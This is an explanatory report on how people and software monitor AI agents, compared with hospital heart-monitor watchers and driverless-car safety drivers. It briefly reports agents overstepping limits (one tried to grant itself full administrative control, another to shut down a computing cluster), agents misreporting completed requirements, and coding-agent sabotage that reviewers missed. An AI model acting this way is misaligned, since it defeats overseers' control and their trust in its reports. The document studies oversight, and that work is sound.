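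For the last study, the researchers built a display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the record. Each person judged eight finished tasks, four with the new display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, but they did not catch more errors with the new display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of seven compared with 3.6.

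Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements misled people. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. Monitors with many agents need summaries because they cannot read everything, but a summary based on an agent's own account repeats the agent's mistakes and makes them more convincing.

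Those participants reviewed finished work. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants watched the agent live and paid close attention to its actions, but many still lost track of whether it was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them.

A dashboard can help people oversee AI agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, tested one with 16 developers at a single company. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on a project of six coding tasks with their usual kind of tools, and up to 20 minutes on another six-task project with ParallelPilot. ParallelPilot divided the tasks among agents, recorded each agent's session and showed each agent's status on a card. A card flashed when its agent had been inactive for a long time, hit an error or asked a question, and a separate notice appeared when an agent reported finishing.

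| Measure | Usual tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Effort of tracking agents, out of seven | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents had finished or needed help, out of seven | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control, out of seven | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, out of seven | 3.94 | 4.13 |

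The display raised capacity by about one agent per person, and developers expected to be comfortable with four agents in future instead of 2.6. Some of the gain may have come from the planning software, because the experiment tested the whole package together. The differences in the last two rows of the table are small enough to be due to chance. Nine of the 16 developers found the agents' output no easier to verify with ParallelPilot than without it.

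A dedicated monitor needs to verify work far more than to keep it moving, but Long and colleagues did not measure how accurately developers verified anything, or require them to review the code. Their flashing cards would shorten the long delays that occurred when drone operators did not realise a drone needed them. But a card would not flash for an agent that did the wrong thing without stopping, reporting an error or asking a question.

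The dashboard may even have weakened some of the knowledge people need to oversee agents. Two developers said that returning to each session to work out its state used to remind them what the agent was doing. They did this less with an updated overview, and another developer described "giving up my internal representation". A dedicated monitor would start without that knowledge and depend on the overview from the first day.

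### What a scientist noticed and what the agents noticed

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scientist and a group of AI agents corrected each other's errors. The scientist directed the agents during three sessions, totalling more than 50 active hours, at an X-ray facility in the United States. A lead agent divided up the work while others ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew charts. Another AI system later used the complete transcripts to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

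The lead agent introduced 45 to 61% of the errors, depending on the session, and caught 41 to 48%, including many of its own. The table shows who caught errors that others had introduced.

| Session | Corrections where the scientist caught another's error | Corrections where the lead agent caught another's error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 18% |
| Second | 8% | 25% |
| Third | 18% | 22% |

These shares are large given that the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text the participants exchanged.

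The scientist also caught a different kind of problem by noticing results that made no physical sense, whereas the agents usually diagnosed problems from code and logs. For example, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place but did not check that it had any effect. The scientist then saw on a chart that the measured points were still falling on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing, and an agent found and corrected the fault in the code.

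The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist made only one repair in all three sessions, which suggests that a person can help by noticing problems even if they leave the repairs to agents.

The transcripts record only errors that somebody found, so they cannot show what share of all errors the scientist caught. They also come from one scientist at one instrument. That scientist had chosen the experiment's aims and knew what the sample should look like. A dedicated monitor would have to get that knowledge from the user or be an expert in the same field.

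### Overseers with a separate role

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people assigned only to watch live AI agents with users who oversee their own agents. Two studies by Google come closest, because their overseers had not asked the AI for anything.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats, while in the others an AI model drafted each message and one of 17 human tutors approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

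The model drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged. This is much lower than the 97% approval rate for commands among Claude Code users, even though the drafts were mostly sound. Tutors made 44% of their changes to adjust the pace, often because a pupil was losing patience with the model's questions, and about 20% to adjust the tone. The tutors' job was to read every message, and they evidently read many of them closely. But they were professionals responsible for the pupil's progress, so they were partly teaching as well as checking.

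After the trial, the tutors reviewed the messages they had changed and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They did not recheck the messages they had approved, so the count leaves out any errors they missed. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show what share of errors the tutors caught. Pupils with the supervised AI did slightly better on the next topic than those with a human tutor alone (66.2% against 60.7%, a gap that could be chance). No pupils received unsupervised AI messages, so it is unknown how much of that difference was due to the supervision.

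Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) separated the roles more completely in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. An AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, while a second AI system checked each of its replies and removed any personal medical advice. The first system then wrote case notes with a proposed diagnosis and a message to the patient. An experienced doctor who had taken no part in the interview read the notes, could consult the transcript, and either approved an edited message or asked for a follow-up appointment.

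The same kind of doctor also oversaw interviews by nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced doctors, who worked under the same restrictions. The final decisions were better when the AI had done the interview. But the study compared interviewers under a single form of oversight, so it doesn't show how dedicated monitors compare with other ways of overseeing the same agents. The doctors also reviewed one finished case at a time. Vedadi and colleagues designed the system so that nobody had to supervise live, and they left the live checking to software.

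### The missing comparison

A direct test would give the same agents, tasks and planted errors to several groups and change only who does the checking.

| Arrangement | Who checks the agents | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| User-overseers | The people who set the tasks | How much harm the usual arrangement stops |
| Dedicated monitor | Users, plus one person with no other task | What the monitor adds, after any drop in the users' own checking |
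| Automated monitor | Software, plus users when they happen to look | Whether software makes the extra person unnecessary |
| Combination | Software, users and a dedicated monitor | What the monitor catches that the others miss |

Users would need to keep working in every group. Recorded sessions are cheaper, but researchers cannot use them to test whether users relax because someone else is watching, or whether a monitor can stop an agent in time.

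The test should plant several kinds of error. Anthropic used plainly dangerous commands, *Looks Fine to Me* used defects in finished code, and the X-ray scientist noticed results that did not match the request. A test with only one of these would mostly measure how well people or software catch that kind of error. The test should also vary the number of agents per monitor, since a monitor who does well with five may fail with 40.

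Each person should work full shifts for several weeks, because none of the existing experiments lasted long enough to show how a monitor's habits change over months. Researchers could track the warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues suggest: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex, and a falling rate of disagreement with the agent. Turan's simulation found that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can let more harm through, and Turan presents that result as a reason to run a study with real people. Such a study could also test what happens when attackers flood the reviewer with requests, which the simulation also covers.

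Such an experiment would need to be large but not impossibly so. The most informative errors are the ones that the software misses. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of those, and suppose that a dedicated monitor could catch 20%. The standard formula for the number of errors needed in each group is

n = (1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p is their average. With hit rates of 5% and 20%, n is about 75. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance.

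In the earlier example with 40 agents, the software missed 0.12 harmful actions an hour. Collecting 75 of them would take 75/0.12 = 625 hours, or 16 monitors working 40 hours each. The real number would be higher, because the formula treats every error as independent, and one person's results tend to be correlated. Most of the cost would come from the users, because each group would need 13 or 14 of them, running about three agents each. Researchers could shorten the test by planting errors more often, but monitors would then learn to expect them, and the test would overstate how well people find rare errors.

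### What the automated monitor leaves for a person

Auto mode's result removes most of the reason to have a person approve routine commands. Even a dedicated monitor four times as good as the testers would catch only about 54% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the software. The software also costs far less per command and does not get worse over a long session.

Software still allows some errors, and the six extra catches by Anthropic's testers are a poor guide to how many of these a dedicated monitor could catch. The testers saw requests for single commands, whereas the X-ray scientist caught errors by looking at results, when each command may have seemed acceptable. A monitor who compares what agents produced with what users wanted would be checking something different from the software, so the two should miss fewer of the same errors. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that this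 comparison takes time and knowledge of the work, which would limit how many agents one person could cover.

A dedicated monitor could also take over from the user in deciding the cases that the software escalates. Auto mode now returns to asking the user after repeated blocks, but by then the user may be far into a long session, when the testers did worst. The monitor should find these cases easier to judge than routine requests because a larger share would be real problems.

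How well a case suits a monitor depends on what the monitor needs to know to judge it. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked for read-only access to billing records and tried to give itself full administrative control. A monitor could see that mismatch without knowing anything else about the task. Another agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed AI training runs in progress. Only someone who knew what was running there could have been certain that nobody wanted the shutdown.

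Giving a person the final decision can also let through dangerous commands that the software had blocked. If auto mode had sent every command it blocked to Anthropic's testers, and they had decided as they did in the experiment, they would have allowed 800 of the 937 dangerous ones. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13%, which is slightly worse than the testers did alone.

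A warning would presumably make people look harder at a command, but perhaps not hard enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. If Anthropic's testers had released 56% of the commands that auto mode blocked, the testers and auto mode together would have stopped 39% of dangerous commands, less than half of what auto mode stopped by itself.

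A company can avoid most of this loss by letting the monitor stop any action but release only some of those the software blocks. Auto mode is already designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A dedicated monitor with similar limits could still release harmless actions that the software had blocked by mistake, but could not release the most damaging ones with one careless click.

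## Hospital staff employed only to watch heart monitors

Researchers have compared hospital wards with and without dedicated heart-monitor staff, but they have not yet compared dedicated monitors of AI agents with users who oversee their own. Many patients outside intensive care wear a small transmitter that sends their heart's electrical signal to a central bank of screens, a system called telemetry. Software raises an alarm when a signal looks abnormal. On some wards, nurses check the screens between their other duties. Other wards employ "monitor watchers", who have no patients to care for and who check each alarm and call a nurse if it seems to matter.

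A monitor watcher's job is much like that of someone watching 40 agents. One person follows dozens of patients, most alarms are false, and real emergencies are rare. The nurse, like a user-overseer, knows the individual case but is busy with other work. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) cites a US survey in which 61% of respondents worked at hospitals with monitor watchers. Most of those watchers sat away from the ward, some in another building.

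### One ward with and without a watcher

In 1997 Marjorie Funk and colleagues published a study of a 26-bed cardiac unit in a university hospital. They compared the records of 1,185 patients from nine months when the unit had a monitor watcher with those of 1,198 patients from nine months when it did not. The watchers were registered nurses who checked alarms as they sounded, recorded important rhythm changes and alerted the patient's own nurse. Without a watcher, each nurse was responsible for watching their own patients. Hoffman reports the results in *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?*

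| Outcome | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained ventricular tachycardia | The heart's lower chambers beat dangerously fast for a prolonged spell | 73 with a watcher, 99 without |
| Slow-rhythm events | The heart beats too slowly and staff treat it | 101 with a watcher, 60 without |
| Ventricular fibrillation | The lower chambers quiver and pump no blood | 6 in total, no significant difference |
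| Asystole | The heart's electrical activity stops | 7 in total, no significant difference |
| Death | | 10 in total, no significant difference |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | A fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers | No significant difference |
| Transfer to intensive care | | No significant difference |

Deaths were too rare for the study to show whether a watcher prevents them. If watchers made no difference, ten deaths would still split seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time. If 0.5% of patients died without a watcher and 0.25% died with one, researchers would need about 9,400 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, according to the formula used earlier to plan an experiment with agents. This unit would have taken nearly six years to treat that many patients under each arrangement.

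The fall in ventricular tachycardia is more encouraging. After adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis, Funk and colleagues found that the odds of it were 36% lower with a watcher. Hoffman thinks the watcher probably noticed milder warning signs, such as extra heartbeats, so treatment could start before an alarm sounded. That is plausible, but the result only just reached statistical significance, and the study tested seven outcomes. If a watcher affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 30% (1 − 0.95⁷).

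The rise in slow-rhythm events is much harder to attribute to chance. It could reflect harm or better detection. The study counted a slow rhythm only if it led to treatment, such as a pacemaker or a change of medicine, so a watcher who noticed more slow rhythms would raise the count even if patients' hearts were no slower than before. Staff may also have given more drugs to prevent fast rhythms, and some of those drugs slow the heart. Hoffman points out that the study gave no details of what caused these events or how staff managed them, so it cannot show which explanation is right. A company that hires a monitor for its agents could likewise see recorded incidents rise simply because somebody is now looking for them.

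Comparing two periods on the same ward keeps the layout and most working methods constant. But other changes between the periods, such as in the staff or in how ill the patients were, could also have affected the results, and the researchers could adjust only for what the records contained.

A companion study by the same team found that watchers can help a ward detect abnormal rhythms more accurately than automatic alarms alone, according to *Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses’ Exposure to Alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Hoffman reads the two studies together as evidence that a watcher improves the detection of some events but not others.

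A larger study found no such benefit. In *Monitor-Watcher Use, Nurses’ Knowledge of Electrocardiographic Monitoring, and Arrhythmia Detection*, Funk, Fennie and colleagues (2021) examined 37 cardiac units in 17 hospitals, 13 of which had watchers. For five days they compared the abnormal rhythms stored in 1,189 patients' monitors with the nurses' notes. The notes were no more accurate in units with watchers (P = 0.94).

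This measure depends on what staff recorded as well as what they noticed. A watcher may have spotted a rhythm and phoned the nurse, who dealt with it and never wrote it down. The measure also leaves out how quickly staff responded. Hospitals were not assigned watchers at random, so those that employ them may differ in other ways. Still, if watchers greatly improved detection, some sign of it should probably have appeared across 37 units.

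Funk and colleagues also gave 1,136 nurses a 20-question test on heart monitoring, to see whether nurses know less about it when someone else watches the monitors. They found no significant link between having dedicated watchers and nurses' scores. This is mildly reassuring for companies that worry about users losing their skills once a human monitor takes over, although a single test cannot show whether nurses' knowledge changed over time.

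### Keeping false alarms away from nurses

Watchers have a clearer effect on the number of alarms that reach nurses. Palchaudhuri and colleagues studied Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, where two watchers at a time covered 66 patients on an average day and up to 96. The watchers were medical assistants with extra training. When the software raised an alert, they could dismiss it or contact the nurse. They had 15 seconds to deal with a suspected lethal rhythm, 30 seconds for an extremely fast or slow heart rate and 60 seconds for a loose wire or a low battery. If the time ran out, the system texted the nurse. If the nurse did not respond, it alerted a more senior nurse.

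Over two months in 2014, the software produced 20,775 alerts, about one every four minutes. Watchers intercepted 87% of them. Some were false, as when a patient's movement looked like a dangerous rhythm. Others were accurate but useless, such as repeated alerts for a fast heartbeat the nurse already knew about.

The two watchers cost about $816 a day in wages, at $17 an hour each and without benefits. They intercepted 296 alerts a day, or about $2.76 per alert. The comparable figure in the example with 40 agents was $5, at a higher wage. Palchaudhuri and colleagues think watchers are cost-effective for most hospitals, because watchers earn less than nurses and can check an alert without walking to the screens.

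The study provides much less evidence about how often watchers recognise real emergencies. The software flagged 6,954 suspected lethal rhythms, and watchers dismissed 74% of them. None of these alerts, dismissed or forwarded, led to an emergency resuscitation. The hospital had seven emergency resuscitations during the study, but five of the patients were not on telemetry, and a different sensor detected the problem in the other two. It is therefore unclear whether the watchers were excellent at telling real emergencies from false ones or had no lethal rhythms to miss.

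Ruppel and Funk (2017), in *Monitor Watchers and Alarm Fatigue*, raise this problem and suggest that researchers check the intercepted alarms for any that the nurse needed to see. They also warn that a watcher with poor judgement can add to nurses' alarm fatigue by phoning them about things that don't matter. A company could run the same check by having an expert review a random sample of the alerts that its agents' human monitor dismissed.

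The automatic text message is a useful safeguard because, when the watchers were too slow, nurses got unnecessary messages instead of missing necessary ones. The drawback was that nurses still received about 45 alarms a day, and Palchaudhuri and colleagues suspect that many got through because the watchers could not keep up.

### How many patients one watcher can follow

Noa Segall of Duke University led a randomised trial on this question, *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015). The 42 participants, technicians and nurses who worked with heart patients, each spent four hours at a simulated monitoring station with 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients. Most of the signals were recordings from real patients. As in the real job, participants had to document events and report them by phone. During the session, a simulated patient went into ventricular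 fibrillation, and the researchers measured how long each participant took to report it.

Response times rose significantly with the number of patients each participant watched. Participants with 48 patients failed to report the emergency within 20 seconds significantly more often than any other group, and participants with more patients also did worse on less urgent events. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence about the effect of patient load than a comparison of different hospitals would be, though each group had only eight or nine participants.

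The slides in *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*, by Joines, King and Segall, list five average response times for technicians in simulated emergencies, ranging from 9.25 to 13.7. The slides show no units or patient loads, but the figures are probably in seconds, one for each of the trial's five loads. If so, tripling the number of patients added only about four and a half seconds to the average. The spread of response times nearly quadrupled, from 1.8 to 7, so the heaviest load would mainly have produced more very slow responses. A company that tracked only the average response time of its human monitors could miss these slow responses.

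The trial does not show that 40 patients is a safe load. It tested no loads between 40 and 48 patients, and the emergency it used is easy to recognise. It also lasted four hours, whereas watchers often work 12-hour shifts. When Ruppel and Funk wrote in 2017, nobody had reported research on how well watchers stay alert over a shift.

Technicians can perform poorly even when they monitor fewer than 40 patients. In *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring* (Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 12 working technicians followed 36 simulated patients for an hour. Only 52% of their responses were correct. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.48, not far above the zero expected from guessing. They also tended to respond only when the evidence was strong.

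Technicians recognised alerts that came with a sound much faster than silent ones. They recognised urgent alerts in nine seconds and two less urgent kinds in 35 and 39 seconds, all of which were audible. They took 13 minutes to recognise advisory alerts, which appeared only on the screen. Advisory alerts were the least important, so technicians may have been right to leave them until later, but such a long delay suggests that they were mostly listening for alarms and not reading the screens. Someone monitoring AI agents would probably also be slow to notice a silent warning on a crowded dashboard.

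Sanghavi and colleagues found no significant decline over the hour, unlike most laboratory vigilance experiments. Audible alarms may have kept the technicians alert, but a study of 12 people could easily have missed a modest decline. The technicians' average workload rating, however, rose from 38 to 64 out of 100.

### When nobody answers the phone

A watcher who recognises an emergency still has to get someone to the bedside. Sandau and Funk describe a 78-year-old woman with an infection whose heart was monitored from another part of the hospital. The technician saw the patient's heart slowing and called the ward, but her nurse was with another patient and the ward put the call on hold. As the technician waited, the patient's heartbeat slowed further and then stopped. A second call went unanswered. The technician wondered whether staff were already treating her, or whether the flat line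 was a false reading. A nurse who had come to take routine measurements found her without a pulse, and the team could not revive her.

The technician detected the problem several minutes before the resuscitation attempt began, so this case would have counted as a success in a study that measured only detection. Being away from the ward made the technician's uncertainty worse, because they couldn't walk to the bed and look.

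Watching many patients at once makes it harder for a technician to follow up a call. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes a technician who saw an abnormal rhythm that looked as if it came from another loose wire and could not reach the nurse. The patient then developed ventricular tachycardia. Hospital rules required a second call after five minutes, but by then the technician was dealing with another patient's worrying rhythm and forgot. In a case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Safety Stories*, staff who could not reach a ward by telephone ran there.

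Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, staged emergencies in two units at each of three working hospitals, timing both the watchers (in 62 simulations) and the ward staff (in 128). Responses were faster when the watchers sat on the same unit as the patients, and slower when nurses felt busier. Experience made no difference. The study also covered the watchers' workload, but the workload findings it reports are about the nurses.

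Responses were faster when watchers contacted the nurse through an intermediary than when they did so directly. An earlier comparison of two hospitals, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Simulations for Comparing Remote Telemetry Monitoring Systems* (2018), found the opposite. An intermediary adds a step but may be easier to reach than a nurse who is washing a patient. Both studies covered few hospitals, so either result could come from other differences between the hospitals. Segall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully isolate the effect of each factor.

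A monitor of agents avoids much of this problem if they have the authority to stop an agent themselves. But if the agent keeps running while the monitor has to ask the user what it was supposed to do, the monitor is in much the same position as the technician on hold.

### The Cleveland Clinic's central unit

In March 2014, the Cleveland Clinic moved its monitor watchers out of the wards and into an off-site unit that followed patients at its main campus and three regional hospitals. Each technician watched up to 48 patients, supervised by more experienced technicians. The unit could phone a patient's nurse or, if the danger seemed immediate, call the hospital's emergency response team directly.

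In 2016, Daniel Cantillon and colleagues published the results of the unit's first 13 months, summarised in Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016). The unit received 99,048 orders for telemetry and sent nurses 410,534 notifications. About half of the notifications concerned heart rhythm or blood pressure. Most of the others reported equipment trouble such as loose wires, according to 2 Minute Medicine, which summarises medical research.

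Emergency teams attended 3,243 patients, 979 of whom had shown a change in heart rhythm or rate within the previous hour. The monitoring unit detected the change and correctly notified staff in 772 of those cases (79%). It also called an emergency team directly for 105 patients whose condition was getting worse. Of these, 27 later had a cardiac arrest, and staff restored circulation in 25.

A hit rate of 79% is respectable for people watching up to 48 patients each, but it does not show how much the unit added. Alarms still sounded on the wards, so nurses may already have known about some of the 772 cases. The count also covers only patients for whom somebody called an emergency team, so it leaves out anyone whose deterioration everybody missed.

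The study compared the 13 months with the previous 13 and did not assign patients or wards to the central unit at random. When the clinic introduced the unit, it also tightened its rules about which patients needed monitoring. The number of monitored patients fell by 15.5%. Cardiac arrests went from 126 to 122, a difference well within chance variation for counts of that size. The results support the claim that the clinic could monitor fewer patients from a distance without a noticeable rise in arrests, but they do not show that the unit prevented any.

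Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* compares the 93% of patients whose circulation returned (25 of 27) with a national survival rate of about 24% after cardiac arrest in hospital. But a patient whose circulation returns may still die days later, and these 27 were people for whom the unit had already called an emergency team.

### Software that chooses which patients to check

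The clinic later gave each technician far more patients. In the Cleveland Clinic interview *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, Cantillon says about a dozen technicians cover 1,100 to 1,200 patients at a time, or nearly 100 each. They can do this because software selects which patients they look at.

The software gives each patient a risk score with three components. It starts with the reason for monitoring, since some conditions lead to more emergencies. It then adds any change in heart rate, blood pressure, breathing or blood oxygen from the patient's recent average. Finally, it adds the ordinary alarms, weighted by how much each type has proved to matter. When the total passes a threshold, the patient's tile turns red. The technician opens it to see the heart signal, recent trends and laboratory results before deciding whether to call.

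Cantillon says that up to a third or even half of the patients flagged this way need some action, compared with fewer than 1% of traditional alarms. The system identifies about 80% of deteriorating patients, close to the 79% in the earlier study. If the two figures are comparable, the clinic roughly doubled the number of patients each technician watches without detecting fewer emergencies. But the figures come from the unit's own director, and nobody has tested the two arrangements side by side.

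*Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* (Cantillon, Burkle and colleagues, 2019) provides the kind of data used for the first component. Emergency teams attended patients in 3.7% of 72,199 telemetry orders at the clinic. The rate was 6.9% for patients with blood clots in the legs or lungs but only 1.3% after heart surgery. The surgical rate may be low partly because skilled wards deal with trouble themselves and call the team less often. A company could calculate similar rates for its agents' tasks, but a low rate may likewise mean that a team is good at fixing problems and so rarely reports them.

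A technician who opens only the red tiles has little chance of finding the remaining 20% or so. *Continuous ECG monitoring versus mobile telemetry* gives some idea of how much an algorithm can miss, by comparing two kinds of portable heart monitor for patients outside hospital. People oversaw the review of every recording from one device, while algorithms largely controlled what the other reported. The first found significant abnormal rhythms in 50% of patients and the second in 24%. The devices differed in other ways, and the reviewers were not under time pressure, so the gap does not measure what someone watching live would add. But it does show that a screen can be free of alerts because the algorithm filtered out an abnormal rhythm.

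Staff may also trust such software too much. *Overreliance on Monitoring Telemetry Systems* reports a warning from the ECRI Institute, a patient-safety organisation, that clinicians who rely on automatic detection could miss potentially lethal rhythms that the software does not detect.

### Judging a heartbeat and judging an agent's action

Ventricular fibrillation is dangerous in every patient, and the response is always to get help immediately. Hospitals can therefore train watchers fairly quickly, and some in the US require only a high school diploma. Few of an AI agent's actions are so unambiguous, because the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user wanted.

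Ruppel and Funk distinguish between judging whether an alarm is valid and judging whether it matters for the patient. A watcher can often tell from the shape of the signal whether an alarm is valid, but judging whether it matters depends on information that is usually at the bedside. The hospital results therefore apply best to alerts that someone monitoring AI agents can judge without asking the user, such as an attempt to switch off a security control that no agent should touch.

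People who watch behaviour seem able to cover far fewer patients than people who watch heart signals. UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, employs "virtual sitters" to observe patients remotely. Virtual sitters usually watch by video for things like a confused patient trying to climb out of bed. Those at UMass began with three patients each and gradually moved to six, with another six as backup for a colleague, according to Healthcare IT News' *UMass Memorial Health proves RPM virtual sitting is as effective as in-person*. A sitter has to interpret what each patient is doing, often with no alarm to direct their attention. Someone who has to work out what each AI agent is trying to do may also be limited to a number closer to six than to 48.

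A person monitoring AI agents may also get less warning than a heart-monitor technician. Many of the Cleveland patients showed a change up to an hour before the emergency, so a technician could spend a minute reading the chart and still alert staff in advance. An agent can delete a database with one command and no earlier sign of trouble. Even the 20 seconds allowed in the 2015 trial would be too long unless software held the command until the monitor decided whether to allow it.

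## Safety drivers and remote operators of driverless cars

Companies that develop driverless cars have hired people as safety drivers and remote operators. A safety driver sits in one car while it drives itself and has to take over if it makes a mistake, much like a dedicated monitor of a single AI agent. The driver may have only two seconds to do this, whereas heart-monitor technicians may have 20 seconds to report an emergency. A remote operator sits in an office and answers requests from many cars, which can usually stop and wait for a reply. This job resembles answering questions from 40 AI agents without watching any of them.

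### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from sensor data, video and phone records.

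Uber told its safety drivers to watch the road and the driving software, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The driver in Tempe had completed three weeks of training and had covered the route 73 times with the software in control. Uber had rewarded the driver for good overall performance a few months earlier.

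The driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The driver looked down toward the phone's location for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap of the route, on the stretch of road where the car hit the pedestrian about 23 minutes later.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
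|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
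| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back the brakes for one second, with no alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |
| 0 | | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, but nothing alerted the driver during that second.

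The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

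### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber then introduced a tablet, which made the notes simpler, and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. This allowed Uber to run more test cars.

Uber gave a second task to drivers whose job had been almost entirely to monitor the car. The NTSB concluded that this change increased the demands on the driver and removed a layer of protection. But the second task did not distract the driver in the Tempe crash, who had last used the tablet about 19 minutes earlier.

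Losing a companion may have mattered more. The NTSB notes that a second person could have noticed the hazard and would also have reminded the driver of their responsibilities. Few people would watch television at work beside a colleague whose job is to record what goes wrong. A companion may do less to prevent ordinary lapses in attention, since silent company made no clear difference in the red-lamp experiments.

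### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It ruled out tiredness and described such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation is plausible, since Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the driver took out the phone before leaving the garage, so the distraction did not come from attention fading during the trip, as it does in vigilance experiments. The records cannot show whether many uneventful trips had taught the driver that watching was unnecessary or the driver simply found the job dull.

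The NTSB also blamed Uber's supervision. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, they found 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe driver before the crash.

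Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then resumed with two people in each car again. The driver now only had to watch the road and take over if needed, while the passenger recorded events and acted as a second monitor. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two, and lowered the top test speed from 45 mph to 25. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped holding back its own system's braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the driving software braked on its own more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

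The crash shows that a trained monitor with only one machine to watch can stop watching for long periods, and that an employer can fail to notice even while filming the monitor. A single crash cannot show how often safety drivers fail or how many accidents they prevent, because there is no crash to investigate when a driver takes over in time. It also cannot show that a second person would have saved the pedestrian.

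### What remote operators do

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, have no safety drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote operators were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per operator, or fewer on the road when some are parked. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per operator-hour.

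These operators answer questions from the cars rather than watching them. When a car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a question to a pool of operators, and a qualified operator replies within seconds on average. The software keeps control of the car while it waits, and it usually resolves the question before the operator does.

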